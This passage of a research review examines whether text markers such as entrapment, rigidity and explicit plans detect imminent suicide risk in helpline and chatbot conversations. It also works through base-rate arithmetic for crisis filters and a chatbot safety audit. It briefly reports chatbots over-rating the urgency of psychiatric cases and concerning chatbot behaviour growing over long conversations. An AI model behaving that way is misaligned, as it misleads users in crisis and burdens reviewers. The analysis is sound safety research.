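Detecting that a person sees few alternatives depends on meaning far more than detecting tempo or fragmentation does. Software cannot count the options a person sees, so researchers look for sentences in which the person says or implies that there are none. Levi-Belz and colleagues' study of Israeli helpline chats is the most direct test of whether such sentences indicate immediate danger. Phrases expressing rigid thinking were slightly more typical of the most urgent chats, but phrases about a suicide plan were much more informative. The people who judged urgency had read the same messages, so these phrases may have influenced their ratings.

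### Narrowing, entrapment and rigidity

Researchers use three overlapping ideas. In the table, the entrapment phrase comes from the Israeli study and the other examples are invented.

| Idea | Meaning | Example | Harmless use of the same words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed alternatives | Seeing few or no options | "There's only one thing left to do" | Finishing a job application |
| Entrapment | Wanting to escape an unbearable situation while every route seems blocked | "I can't get out of this" | Complaining about a phone contract |
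| Cognitive rigidity | Difficulty changing perspective or thinking of alternatives | "There's no other way to look at it" | Arguing about a film |

Narrowed alternatives refers to the few options a person can see at the moment, whereas rigidity can be a lifelong style of thinking. Entrapment adds a wish to escape. The concept comes from "arrested flight", the state of an animal or person who has been beaten and cannot get away. *From defeat to non-suicidal self-injury* distinguishes entrapment from defeat, the sense of having lost a struggle or one's standing.

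These distinctions are hard to maintain in practice. *Defeat, Entrapment, and Hopelessness* describes the three states in its title as similar in concept and in the data. *Testing a German Adaption of the Entrapment Scale* reports that entrapment is also closely linked to ordinary depression. A program that classifies "I can't get out of this" as entrapment and "it will never get better" as hopelessness may be separating phrases that express much the same state.

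Theories also disagree about what entrapment predicts. In Galynker's suicide crisis syndrome, frantic entrapment is the core of the acute state. In the integrated motivational-volitional model, entrapment turns defeat into suicidal thoughts, and other factors determine whether the person acts on them. *Defeat, Entrapment, and Positive Future Thinking* therefore predicted that defeat and entrapment would distinguish adolescents who had thought about suicide from those who had not, but would not distinguish those who had attempted it from those who had only thought about it. If this prediction is right, talk of having no way out is a good reason to ask about suicide but a poor guide to how soon someone might act.

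### Turning an idea into something software can count

Levi-Belz and colleagues built a lexicon of phrases sorted into 38 categories. They wrote phrases to represent each psychological factor, adapted others from questionnaires and searched 200 chats for more. The categories contained 20 to more than 400 phrases each. Two suicide specialists independently assigned sentences from 50 chats to categories and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.811. The specialists also rated how well the phrases represented their categories in another 50 chats, giving an average of 4.14 out of 5.

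These checks show that the phrases are sensible, but not how many people who feel trapped would use one of them. The software in *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, a companion study from the same helpline, allowed for common variations in wording and punctuation but not for looser matches. People can easily describe feeling trapped in words that aren't on any list.

In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) used a more flexible method on chats from Crisis Text Line, an American service. Their program converts each clause into a vector and compares it with typical phrases for 49 risk factors, so it can recognize paraphrases. It still doesn't account for context and could mistake a complaint about having no way out of a phone contract for a crisis.

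A language model can take context into account, but an early attempt to detect entrapment with one produced many false positives. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, includes a case study of 221 posts from a Reddit suicide forum. Two trained coders had marked which posts expressed entrapment, with agreement of 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The survey's lead author spent about 20 hours refining instructions for GPT-4 on 121 of the posts, and an automated tool then found better ones. On the other 100 posts, the best instructions achieved a sensitivity of 95.2% and a precision of 38.5%, which corresponds to finding 20 of the 21 posts with entrapment and wrongly flagging 32 of the other 79.

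One of the instructions tested told the model to count only explicit statements of being trapped. Sensitivity fell to 33% in its first test. Clinical experts who read the posts found that people often expressed entrapment indirectly. One post described an eviction in ten days, a demotion and two months of unpaid rent without saying that the writer felt trapped.

The model's results were also erratic. The instructions accidentally included a background email twice, and removing the duplicate made the results noticeably worse. Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model's ratings match those of trained readers about who sounds trapped, because nobody knew what happened to the writers.

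### The Israeli helpline study

Sahar's staff had judged that 312 of the 3,309 chats (9.4%) showed imminent risk. With so few urgent cases, a program can appear accurate by calling every chat non-urgent. Levi-Belz and colleagues therefore repeated the urgent chats during training (oversampling). They then used logistic regression, which estimates an odds ratio for each category of phrases while holding the other categories constant.

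The model had an AUC of 0.688, a recall of 49.2% and a precision of 46.7%, so it missed about half of the urgent chats, and slightly more than half of its flags were wrong.

The reported precision may be too high. The paper's methods section does not state how common urgent chats were in the test data. If they made up 9.4%, the precision and recall imply a specificity of about 94%, and a detector with that recall and specificity would normally have an AUC of at least 0.72. The precision, recall and AUC are easier to reconcile if urgent chats made up 17% or more of the test data. In that case, precision across all 3,309 chats would be no higher than about 31%.

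The table shows nine of the 13 categories with significant results.

| Phrases about | Odds ratio for imminent risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A specific plan and intent | 1.77 | 1.62 to 1.93 |
| Suicidal ideation | 1.30 | 1.20 to 1.41 |
| Tolerance of pain | 1.21 | 1.10 to 1.34 |
| Cognitive rigidity | 1.19 | 1.08 to 1.30 |
| Being a burden to others | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Emotional pain | 0.87 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
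| Irritability | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.95 |
| Depressive symptoms | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.90 |
| Absenteeism | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.78 |

The entrapment category was not significant for whole chats. The rigidity category was, but its effect was small. For a chat with the average 9.4% chance of being urgent, one step up in rigidity phrases would raise the chance to about 11%, compared with 15.5% for one step up in phrases about a plan.

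Even the small effect of rigidity may be less certain than it looks. If the confidence intervals come from data with repeated chats, they are too narrow, because the repeats make the dataset appear larger than it is. And with 38 categories, about two would reach significance by chance.

### Why visible pain pointed the other way

A system that treats visible agitation or pain as the sign of greatest danger would tend to put the Israeli chats in the wrong order. If only one counselor were free, someone who stated a plan in two flat sentences might have to wait behind someone who wrote at length about their pain.

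Levi-Belz and colleagues suggest that pain and depression are more typical of people who have been suicidal for a long time. The course of the conversation could also explain the result, because once someone reveals a plan, the counselor has to concentrate on their safety and has less time to talk about feelings. A chatbot should therefore not treat a calm tone or the absence of pain as a warning sign in itself.

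Pain can still help distinguish suicidal people from others. Entwistle and colleagues summarize earlier research in which posts about suicide and self-injury contained more negative emotion than other posts. Rising anger may matter too. Kim and colleagues describe a longitudinal study in which increasing anger and decreasing positive emotion distinguished suicide attempts from lower-risk states. A chatbot could reasonably ask an angry or anguished user about suicide, but the user's answer, rather than the intensity of the anguish, should determine how urgently it responds.

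### What a first message can show

Levi-Belz and colleagues also fitted separate models at different points in the chats. A quarter of the way through, the odds ratio was already 1.56 for phrases about a plan and 1.33 for phrases about suicidal ideation. In the results section, they highlight rigidity at 55% of the way through (odds ratio 1.22) and entrapment at 70% (1.10). In a chat of average length, 37 minutes, those points would come after about 20 and 26 minutes.

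The paper's discussion section gives a somewhat different account. It describes entrapment as informative through most of the chat and fading only at the end. It describes rigidity as stable throughout in one place and as more prominent from the middle onward in another. The exact timing is therefore doubtful, but explicit statements were the strongest signal at every stage.

People may need time before they can say they feel trapped, and some may say it only when asked. Counselors' questions also affect when people talk explicitly about suicide. At Crisis Text Line, counselors ask about suicidal thoughts, then plans, then access to means, then whether the person might act within 48 hours. Low and colleagues found that a model given the first three-quarters of a conversation predicted emergency interventions about as well as one given all of it.

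These results don't support judging a user by their first message. If it includes "there's no way out of this," the chatbot has a reason to ask what the person means, but the results don't show that the person is in immediate danger. The absence of such a phrase doesn't show that the person is safe either, because it may come 20 minutes later or never. A live system also can't tell when a conversation is 55% complete, and many chatbot conversations end after a few messages. Unless the chatbot asks what the person means, it may never receive the kind of answer that made the helpline chats informative.

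### When the same text decides the outcome

The Israeli study measured whether staff escalated a chat, not whether the person attempted suicide, and staff made that decision from the same messages that the software later analyzed. When someone discloses a specific plan, the volunteer typically consults the supervisor, who may then call the police. Phrases about a plan therefore predict escalation partly because they prompt it. In some urgent chats, the model did not have to predict an emergency, because the person said that an attempt was already under way.

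Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that suicidal ideation without a plan was also associated with imminent risk, even though it does not routinely trigger a rescue. This is a fair point, but the supervisors had read those statements too. The result for rigidity has the same weakness, because a counselor who hears that nothing else is possible may become more worried and escalate the case. The result could also understate the link between rigidity and risk if counselors overlooked rigid thinking in people who later attempted suicide.

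This problem is even worse in the American study. Low and colleagues tested their model on 206 chats that ended with a request for emergency services and 2,152 in which people expressed suicidal desire but had no plan, means or timeframe. They chose these groups to make the contrast as clear as possible. As a result, explicit content largely defines the groups, and the comparison leaves out anyone who had a plan but whom the counselor calmed.

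Mentions of lethal means were the most useful feature. Entrapment ranked 17th, with about one-twentieth the importance of lethal means, just above active suicidal ideation and planning. Those two probably ranked low because mentions of means had already given the model most of the same information, so entrapment's higher rank does not mean it is as informative as a stated plan. Talk of police and incarceration ranked fourth, perhaps because people discuss the police after a counselor raises the possibility of calling them.

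The third most useful feature was structural: people in the intervention chats wrote more relative to their counselors. This is one of the few results that support a marker that doesn't depend on meaning, but the reason may just be that counselors write less while consulting a supervisor.

Research on forum posts often has the same flaw. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues) defined high-risk posts by their language about planning, attempts and explicit intent, then reported that these posts often mentioned planning and attempts. In *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media* (Lao, Lane and Suominen, 2022), experts and crowdworkers assigned the risk labels after reading users' posts. The models reached AUCs of 0.66 to 0.68, which measure how well they reproduced those readers' impressions.

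Researchers can assign risk labels from one text and look for signals in another. *Detection of Suicidal Ideation in Clinical Interviews for Depression* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rated the suicide risk of 305 adults in Hong Kong from their answers to one question about suicidal thoughts. It then tested whether a model could identify the high-risk group from answers to a different question, about worries over their health, and the model reached an AUC of 0.76. But only 13 people were at high risk, and all of them were depressed, compared with 23% of the nonsuicidal group, so the model may have been detecting depression. The study's design is still the right one to copy, though it counted general word categories rather than signs of narrowing.

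### Later attempts and suicide notes

No study seems to have measured narrowing in people's writing and then recorded whether they attempted suicide. *In their own words* comes closest, with case studies of five adolescents who were hospitalized during a phone-keyboard study, four of them after a suicide attempt. Suicide-related language increased in the ten days beforehand in four of the five cases, and one participant used 11 times their usual amount on the day before. Similar increases also occurred at other times, and the researchers did not measure entrapment or rigidity.

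Explicit words are an imperfect signal in everyday typing as well. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* found that most of the suicide-related language did not express genuine, current suicidal thoughts. Teenagers joke and exaggerate, and matching their words against a list of phrases cannot separate those uses from genuine ones.

In the study by Ammerman and colleagues, participants reported for themselves whether they were planning suicide, so the label did not depend on anyone's reading of the text. People were more likely to report some planning when words about suicidal thoughts appeared on their screens more often than usual. Words about hopelessness had no significant association with planning. Hopelessness is not the same as narrowing, but the result weakens the case for expecting a bleak outlook to reveal a plan that explicit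 words do not.

Questionnaires provide better evidence that feeling trapped comes before suicidal thoughts. In *Longitudinal Temporal Mediation Within the Motivational Phase*, which surveyed 2,401 people three times, entrapment modestly predicted later suicidal ideation even after accounting for earlier ideation. *From defeat to non-suicidal self-injury* cites a study of 185 Scottish adolescents in which entrapment predicted self-harm over six months. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite a study of patients hospitalized after a suicide attempt, in which entrapment predicted further attempts. But *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?*, a 2024 review, concludes that it is unclear whether entrapment comes before suicidal thoughts in adolescents. None of these studies used people's ordinary writing, and predictions over months are of little help in judging whether someone is in immediate danger.

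The evidence for rigidity is even weaker. *Psychological, social, and neurobiological correlates of non-suicidal self-injury and suicidal behavior* describes a meta-analysis of 42 studies in which the correlation between flexible thinking and suicidal thoughts or behavior was −0.13. Flexibility therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation.

Suicide notes come from people who are known to have died, so they avoid the problem of circular labels. Researchers have long read them for signs of constriction. *Suicide in Italy*, a forensic review, says that many notes contain words such as "always" and "never" and that these indicate entrapment, but it doesn't report how often they appear. *Linguistic Oddness and Cognitive Process Markers in Turkish Suicide Notes* applies Shneidman's theory to 20 texts, some genuine and others from novels and television dramas. That comparison may help investigators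 recognize forged notes, but it cannot show how a suicidal person's writing changes as the danger becomes more immediate.

The larger collections also have problems. *Cognitive networks detect structural patterns and emotional complexity in suicide notes* used 139 English notes that averaged 120 words and had no information about the writers' backgrounds. The researchers combined all the notes into one network of linked words, so the results describe the collection rather than any one writer. Stella, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Networks and Text Analysis Identify Anxiety as a Key Dimension*, also studied 139 notes and found that most of the vocabulary in the notes was positive, so a detector that looks for negative language could miss many of them. They concluded that anxiety, rather than narrowing, was a key feature of the notes, but their comparison texts were lists of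 emotions recalled by 200 other people.

People who write suicide notes have often already decided to die and want to apologize, explain or say goodbye, which is usually not the purpose of a chat message. To test whether thinking narrows before a suicidal act, researchers would need to compare notes with the same people's earlier writing, or with messages from people who were equally suicidal but did not act.

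### Does narrowing add to explicit content?

The best evidence that talk of having no way out signals immediate danger is the odds ratio for rigidity in the Israeli chats, because the model already accounted for phrases about plans and suicidal thoughts. But a phrase list misses many explicit statements. If people who wrote rigidly also described their plans in words that were not on the list, the odds ratio would partly reflect information that a careful reader would have found in those plans. The published results do not show how much accuracy the model would lose without the rigidity phrases.

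*Machine Learning–Based Suicide Risk Prediction Model for Suicidal Trajectory on Social Media* cites a Facebook study in which a model that included known risk factors did better than one that predicted risk directly from posts. Psychological theory may therefore help software assess risk from text, but the model combined many factors, so the result doesn't show whether narrowing alone is useful.

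In the companion study, the factor closest to narrowing was hopelessness. Among 17,564 Sahar chats, it was one of the strongest predictors of whether a user had expressed suicidal thoughts. In the study of imminent risk, where everyone was suicidal, hopelessness was not a significant predictor. Similarly, talk of having no way out can probably help identify distressed people who may be suicidal and have not said so, but it probably does little to help judge urgency once someone has disclosed a plan.

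Helplines could run a useful first test on chats they already hold. Trained readers would see each conversation only up to the point just before any mention of a plan, and rate how trapped the person sounded. Researchers would then check whether those ratings predicted that the person would later disclose a plan. The ratings and the outcome would therefore come from different parts of the text.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to follow helpline and chatbot users after the conversation. With users' consent, they would ask about suicide attempts over the following week and check hospital and death records. One group of readers would rate narrowing in the conversations with all explicit statements removed, and another would rate only the explicit statements. The important comparison would be among people who denied having a plan.

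Suppose 5,000 such people took part and 1% attempted suicide within the week. If 42% of those 50 people had sounded trapped, compared with 21% of the others (the share in the forum posts that GPT-4 labeled), the risk would be about 2% for people who sounded trapped and 0.7% for everyone else. A study of this size could detect that difference. If only 30% of those who attempted suicide had sounded trapped, the difference could be due to chance, and the study would need many more people. The researchers would also have to analyze separately anyone whom the police or a counselor had reached in time, because those people may have been in danger even if they made no attempt.

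## How many false alarms and missed cases to expect

A detector that correctly classifies 99% of people in crisis and 99% of everyone else would still be wrong about most of the chatbot users it flags. People in crisis are such a small share of users that the 1% of other users it misclassifies would far outnumber the people in crisis it flags. Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because finding them requires searching the conversations the detector did not flag.

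Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value from three numbers:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is the share of all users who are in crisis and flagged. The denominator adds the share who are flagged but not in crisis. For the earlier example of 1,000 users, the rule gives 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.098) = 12.5%, as before.

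### The base rate among ChatGPT users

The best available base rate for a general chatbot is still OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of 0.15% of weekly users. In May 2026, OpenAI described such cases as rare but gave no newer figure. The company also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

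OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably. If its system wrongly counted one in every 1,000 unaffected users, and OpenAI did not correct for those errors, the true rate would be about 0.05% rather than the estimated 0.15%. But the estimate covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the base rate for acute distress is probably higher than 0.15%, though nobody has measured it.

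### What an accurate filter would do at that rate

The Verily filter that Nelson and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2% on 1,800 messages written by a language model. If 0.15% of a million users were in crisis, there would be 1,500 such users. At those rates, the filter would find 1,485 of them and wrongly flag about 8,000 other people, so only 16% of the people it flagged would be in crisis (its positive predictive value).

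The researchers also tested the filter on 794 messages from an NVIDIA safety dataset. Sensitivity barely changed, at 98.2%, but specificity fell to 85.9%. At those rates, the filter would find 1,473 of the 1,500 crises and wrongly flag about 141,000 people, so only 1% of its flags would be correct.

The study compared the filter with two general moderation tools. The last three columns below apply each result to a million users at a base rate of 0.15%.

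| Filter and test messages | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily, on Verily's messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 1,485 | 8,000 | 16% |
| Verily, on NVIDIA's messages | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1,473 | 141,000 | 1% |
| OpenAI, on Verily's messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 629 | 1,000 | 39% |
| OpenAI, on NVIDIA's messages | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1,323 | 101,000 | 1% |
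| NVIDIA, on Verily's messages | 75.9% | 75.6% | 1,139 | 244,000 | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA, on NVIDIA's messages | 90.7% | 88.6% | 1,361 | 114,000 | 1% |

OpenAI's tool has the highest predictive value in the table because it raised only one false alarm in Verily's 900 non-crisis messages. But it missed 523 of the 900 crises, partly because the dataset includes abuse, neglect and other dangers that the tool was not designed to detect. One false alarm is also too few to estimate specificity precisely. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from 99.4% to 100%, and at 99.4% the predictive value would drop from 39% to 9%.

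Nelson and colleagues themselves projected that 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be right. They assumed that 2% of messages would show a crisis, which is 13 times the rate OpenAI reports among weekly users. Even so, they concluded that the number of false alarms rules out fully automatic use and that people should review the flags. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI says a million ChatGPT users talk about suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, which would mean about 7.6 million flags a week even at the better specificity. If each took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need about 16,000 full-time reviewers.

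#### Which specificity is more realistic

Both of Verily's test sets differ from ordinary chatbot traffic. The non-crisis messages in the first set covered topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis, and most of its crisis messages were explicit. The second set came from the suicide and self-harm part of an NVIDIA dataset, so its harmless messages were probably much easier to mistake for a crisis.

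Most people use a general chatbot for things like recipes and computer code, which a filter should almost never flag. Suppose 5% of users write something sad, angry or darkly funny in a given week, and the filter has a specificity of 85.9% for them and never wrongly flags anyone else. It would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million users, close to the 8,000 in the first row. So a predictive value of around 16% is a reasonable guess for a good filter, and 1% is probably too pessimistic.

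However, these totals assume that the filter makes one decision about each user per week, whereas Nelson and colleagues tested it on single messages. If a user sends 20 messages a week, the filter has 20 chances to make a mistake. With a specificity of 99.2% per message and independent errors, 15% of users who are not in crisis would trigger at least one false alarm in a week, or about 148,000 per million. Real errors are not independent, because someone who jokes about death may trigger the filter repeatedly while most people never do, so the true number should be lower.

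Specificity also depends on how developers write a system's instructions. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) compared two ways of checking a mental-health chatbot's replies and found false crisis alarm rates of 28.4% for a language-model judge and 48.1% for a rule system that clinicians helped write. When the team revised the rules and the instructions for applying them, the share of borderline prompts that led to a blocked reply rose from 6% to 16%. Rewording the instructions accounted for 44 of the 50 additional blocks, and the new rules for the other six.

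Current chatbots also tend to raise false alarms when asked directly how urgent a case is. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, gave each chatbot 112 messages describing psychiatric problems of varying urgency. The chatbots chose the wrong urgency level in 786 of 1,680 trials, and in 97% of those they rated the case too urgent. They still underrated the urgency in 8% of the trials where at least three-quarters of clinicians considered the case an emergency, even though each message contained all the information needed to judge it. Real users often leave out some of that information, so chatbots may well miss more emergencies in practice.

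### An audit of real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors work for the company. The users had agreed to share their data for research and may differ from other users in how distressed or trusting they are.

The chatbot can offer crisis resources, such as the number of the American suicide and crisis line. A separate safety classifier monitors users' messages during the conversation and displays a banner with similar resources. For the audit, a language-model judge read each finished conversation four times and decided whether it showed suicidal thoughts or self-injury.

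The researchers also drew 600 conversations at random and had clinicians read them without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, giving it a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 99.2% and a positive predictive value of 55%.

#### What six cases can prove

Catching six out of six cases is encouraging, but a much weaker judge could have done it by luck. A judge with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch six cases in a row 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). At a sensitivity of 54%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, it would do so 2.5% of the time. The result therefore rules out a judge that misses most cases, but not one that misses two in five.

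A judge would have to catch 72 cases out of 72 to show with the same confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%. Clinicians would need to read about 7,200 random Ash conversations to find that many cases, or about 48,000 conversations at ChatGPT's base rate of 0.15%.

Stamatis and colleagues make the uncertainty sound smaller by reporting missed cases as a share of all conversations. The chatbot had given crisis resources in all six cases, so they conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.5% of conversations contain a case where it gives none. But only about 1% of conversations contained a case, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all conversations would mean that about half the people who needed resources did not get them.

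The sample measures specificity much better, with a confidence interval of 98.1% to 99.7%, because it contained 594 conversations without suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge had the same specificity among ChatGPT users and missed nobody, about 15% of its flags would be correct (range 7% to 33%). That is close to the estimate for the Verily filter, but here the specificity comes from real conversations.

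Perfect scores on small tests are common. Yenikent, Vinijtrongjit and Ng (2026) report in *Copewell* that their wellness app detected 30 out of 30 crises, a result compatible with a sensitivity as low as 88%. The 30 scenarios included frustrated exaggerations meant to test for false alarms, and the app tended to treat these as crises too, so the paper's reported 100% precision is hard to accept.

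#### What the safety classifier missed

In the full audit, clinicians reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
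| Confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with crisis resources from the chatbot | 42 | 35 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury rather than suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to contact someone but did not mention a crisis line.

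The 77 cases are good evidence for having more than one safeguard, especially when the second can follow the meaning of a conversation. One user had explained a private code for self-harm and later wrote only in that code. The classifier did not flag the coded messages, but the chatbot understood them and offered help.

The classifier alone did much worse. If 1% of the 20,000 conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury, as in the random sample, there were about 200 cases, and the classifier missed about 80 of them, or 40%. Because the sample was small, the true number of cases could be anywhere from about 70 to 430, but even with 430 cases the classifier would have missed nearly a fifth.

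The paper's headline failure rate of 0.38% is also too low, because it is based on all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, including 264 in which clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Dividing the three failures by the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed gives the chatbot a failure rate of 3.8%.

In the September batch, a single reading was enough for a flag, and only 16% of the conversations that clinicians reviewed contained a real case. The reviewers could not keep up, so the company required three readings out of four for the December batch, and the share rose to 51%. The stricter rule may have missed few cases without crisis resources, since none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags was such a case.

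The audit covers only users who revealed something in writing, because the clinicians read the same text as the judge and would have counted a user who hid suicidal thoughts as a non-case. The judge's instructions also tell it not to flag hopelessness without evidence that the person sees death as the solution. The results therefore do not show how well any of these systems would find people whose distress appears only in how they write.

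Many studies cannot estimate missed cases. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used several detectors to look for risky behavior in chatbots' replies and had people check the flags. In one test, 96.6% of the best detector's flags were right. But the researchers could not estimate how much the detectors had missed, because nobody had read a representative sample of the replies. A developer who checks only flagged conversations will find false alarms but not most of the missed cases.

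### An older study from a helpline

Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023), in *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, worked with 5,992 text conversations from SafeUT, a crisis service in Utah. Its counselors had rated 14.7% of them as higher risk. The researchers trained a classifier on most of the conversations using RoBERTa, an early language model, and tested it on the rest. The classifier missed 38% of the higher-risk conversations and wrongly flagged 7% of the others. About 60% of the conversations it flagged were higher-risk.

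This classifier missed 38% of cases despite an AUC of 0.90. A simpler model based on word frequencies had almost the same AUC, 0.88, but missed 60% of the higher-risk conversations and wrongly flagged only 2% of the others. Much of the difference in error rates came from the models' different thresholds.

The counselors, rather than the classifier, may have made some of the errors. Four reviewers reread the 65 test conversations on which the counselors and the classifier disagreed.

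| | Conversations | Reviewers agreed with the classifier | Reviewers agreed with the counselor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the classifier | 32 | 15 | 17 |
| Wrongly flagged by the classifier | 33 | 13 | 20 |

These figures come from the paper's table. According to the paper's text, reviewers considered only 40% of the wrongly flagged conversations lower risk, but in the table, they considered about 40% higher risk. The text seems to have the two categories reversed.

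The reviewers agreed with the classifier in 28 of the 65 disagreements. If their verdicts replaced the counselors' in those 65 conversations, the classifier's sensitivity would rise from about 64% in this test to about 80%. That figure would be too high, because the reviewers did not reread the conversations where the classifier and the counselor agreed. They would probably have found errors there too, and correcting those could only have lowered the classifier's score.

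The study is most useful today for showing how much the setting matters. If the classifier had the same error rates among ChatGPT users, it would find 930 of 1,500 crises per million users and raise about 71,000 false alarms. Its predictive value would fall from 60% to 1.3%. The next table repeats this calculation for the two Verily results, using the base rates from the studies above.

| Setting | Base rate | Predictive value at 99.2% specificity | Predictive value at 85.9% specificity |
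|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users in a week | 0.15% | 16% | 1% |
| Ash conversations | 1.0% | 56% | 7% |
| Utah helpline conversations | 14.7% | 96% | 55% |

A filter that works well for a helpline could therefore be almost useless for a general chatbot. Researchers can also create a misleading base rate by choosing which texts to include. In Krishnan and colleagues' suicide-forum data, 41% of the posts are in the most severe category, partly because the researchers looked for posts at the less common severity levels. They warn against using the data to predict how many alerts a real system would produce.

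### Whether weak markers add up

Supporters of the form view can reply that markers can be used together. A user who writes in absolutes, types unusually fast, sends broken sentences and sees no way out is more worrying than someone who does only one of these things. This argument is sound in principle, because likelihood ratios multiply when markers are independent.

Absolutist words had a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in the Dutch helpline chats, compared with the counselors' messages. Four independent markers of that strength would have a combined ratio of 1.9⁴, or about 13. If 1 in 1,000 users is in acute distress, showing all four markers would raise a user's probability of acute distress from 0.1% to about 1.3% (odds of 13 to 999). About 99% of the users who show all four would therefore not be in acute distress. From the same starting point, it would take 11 such markers to make acute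 distress more likely than not.

Few people in crisis would show all four markers at once. Suppose each marker appears in 57% of people in crisis and 30% of everyone else, which gives a ratio of 1.9. All four would appear together in about 11% of people in crisis and 0.8% of the rest. Among 100,000 users, 100 of whom are in crisis, a rule that required all four would find about 11 of them and wrongly flag 809 other people.

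A model can use the markers more efficiently by adding up their strengths instead of requiring all of them to be present. If four independent markers each had a Cohen's d of 0.5, the best combination would have a d of 1.0 and an AUC of about 0.76. At 90% specificity, it would find 39% of people in crisis. At a base rate of 0.15%, fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be in crisis.

Real markers also tend to appear together. An angry person may write in absolutes, type fast and break off sentences, so the second and third signs add little information once the first has appeared. Suppose among people who use absolutist words, fragmented writing appears in 60% of those in crisis and 50% of the others. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1.2 instead of 1.9. If overlap weakened the third and fourth markers in the same way, the combined ratio would be 3.3, and the chance of acute distress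 would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in 1,000.

Detectors that read explicit content provide much stronger evidence than any of these combinations. At a base rate of 0.15%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of 666 to raise the probability of a crisis to 50%. The Verily filter had a ratio of 124 on Verily's own messages and 7 on NVIDIA's, and the Ash judge had a ratio of about 119.

Weak markers might be more useful for sorting users whom such a filter has already flagged. If a marker with a ratio of 1.9 were independent of the filter's errors, it would raise a flagged user's chance of being in crisis from 16% to 26%, which could help reviewers decide which conversations to read first. But the filter's false alarms are likely to come from people who are upset, angry or exaggerating, and these people probably show the same markers more often than other users who aren't in crisis. Testing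 the idea would require measuring how often the markers appear in true alarms and in false alarms.

### Danger that builds over days

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help replying to friends' invitations one week and for polite ways to decline them the next. By the third week, they no longer mention friends, write mostly at four in the morning, and ask only about work they have fallen behind on. A filter that checks one message at a time would flag nothing, and most people would find no single conversation alarming.

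Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk in chatbot use often builds gradually, through lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and growing preoccupation with the chatbot. They criticize safety tests for scoring a single reply or a conversation of about five turns, when harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of messages over days or weeks. Their evidence is mainly clinical experience and publicly reported cases, so it is not yet clear how often risk builds slowly and how often it arises within hours.

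Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm and confirmed only 69 user messages that expressed suicidal thoughts. Signs of delusional thinking were far more common, appearing in 15.5% of user messages. The researchers selected people with delusions rather than people in suicidal crisis, and their strict threshold probably missed some suicidal messages. Even so, a filter that looked only for suicidal statements would have found very little in these long and harmful conversations.

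The chatbot may also become less safe as the conversation continues. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated 810 conversations with vulnerable users and found that the chatbots' concerning behavior increased from turn to turn. It built up gradually in some conversations, while in others it appeared soon after the first turn and persisted, or rose and then declined. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in longer conversations.

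OpenAI has since tried to carry information between conversations. Its system writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, keeps them for a limited time and uses them when relevant. OpenAI reports that, in tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. It does not say how often responses were safe before the change, so the number of remaining failures is unknown. It also gives no false-alarm rate, although it found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes.

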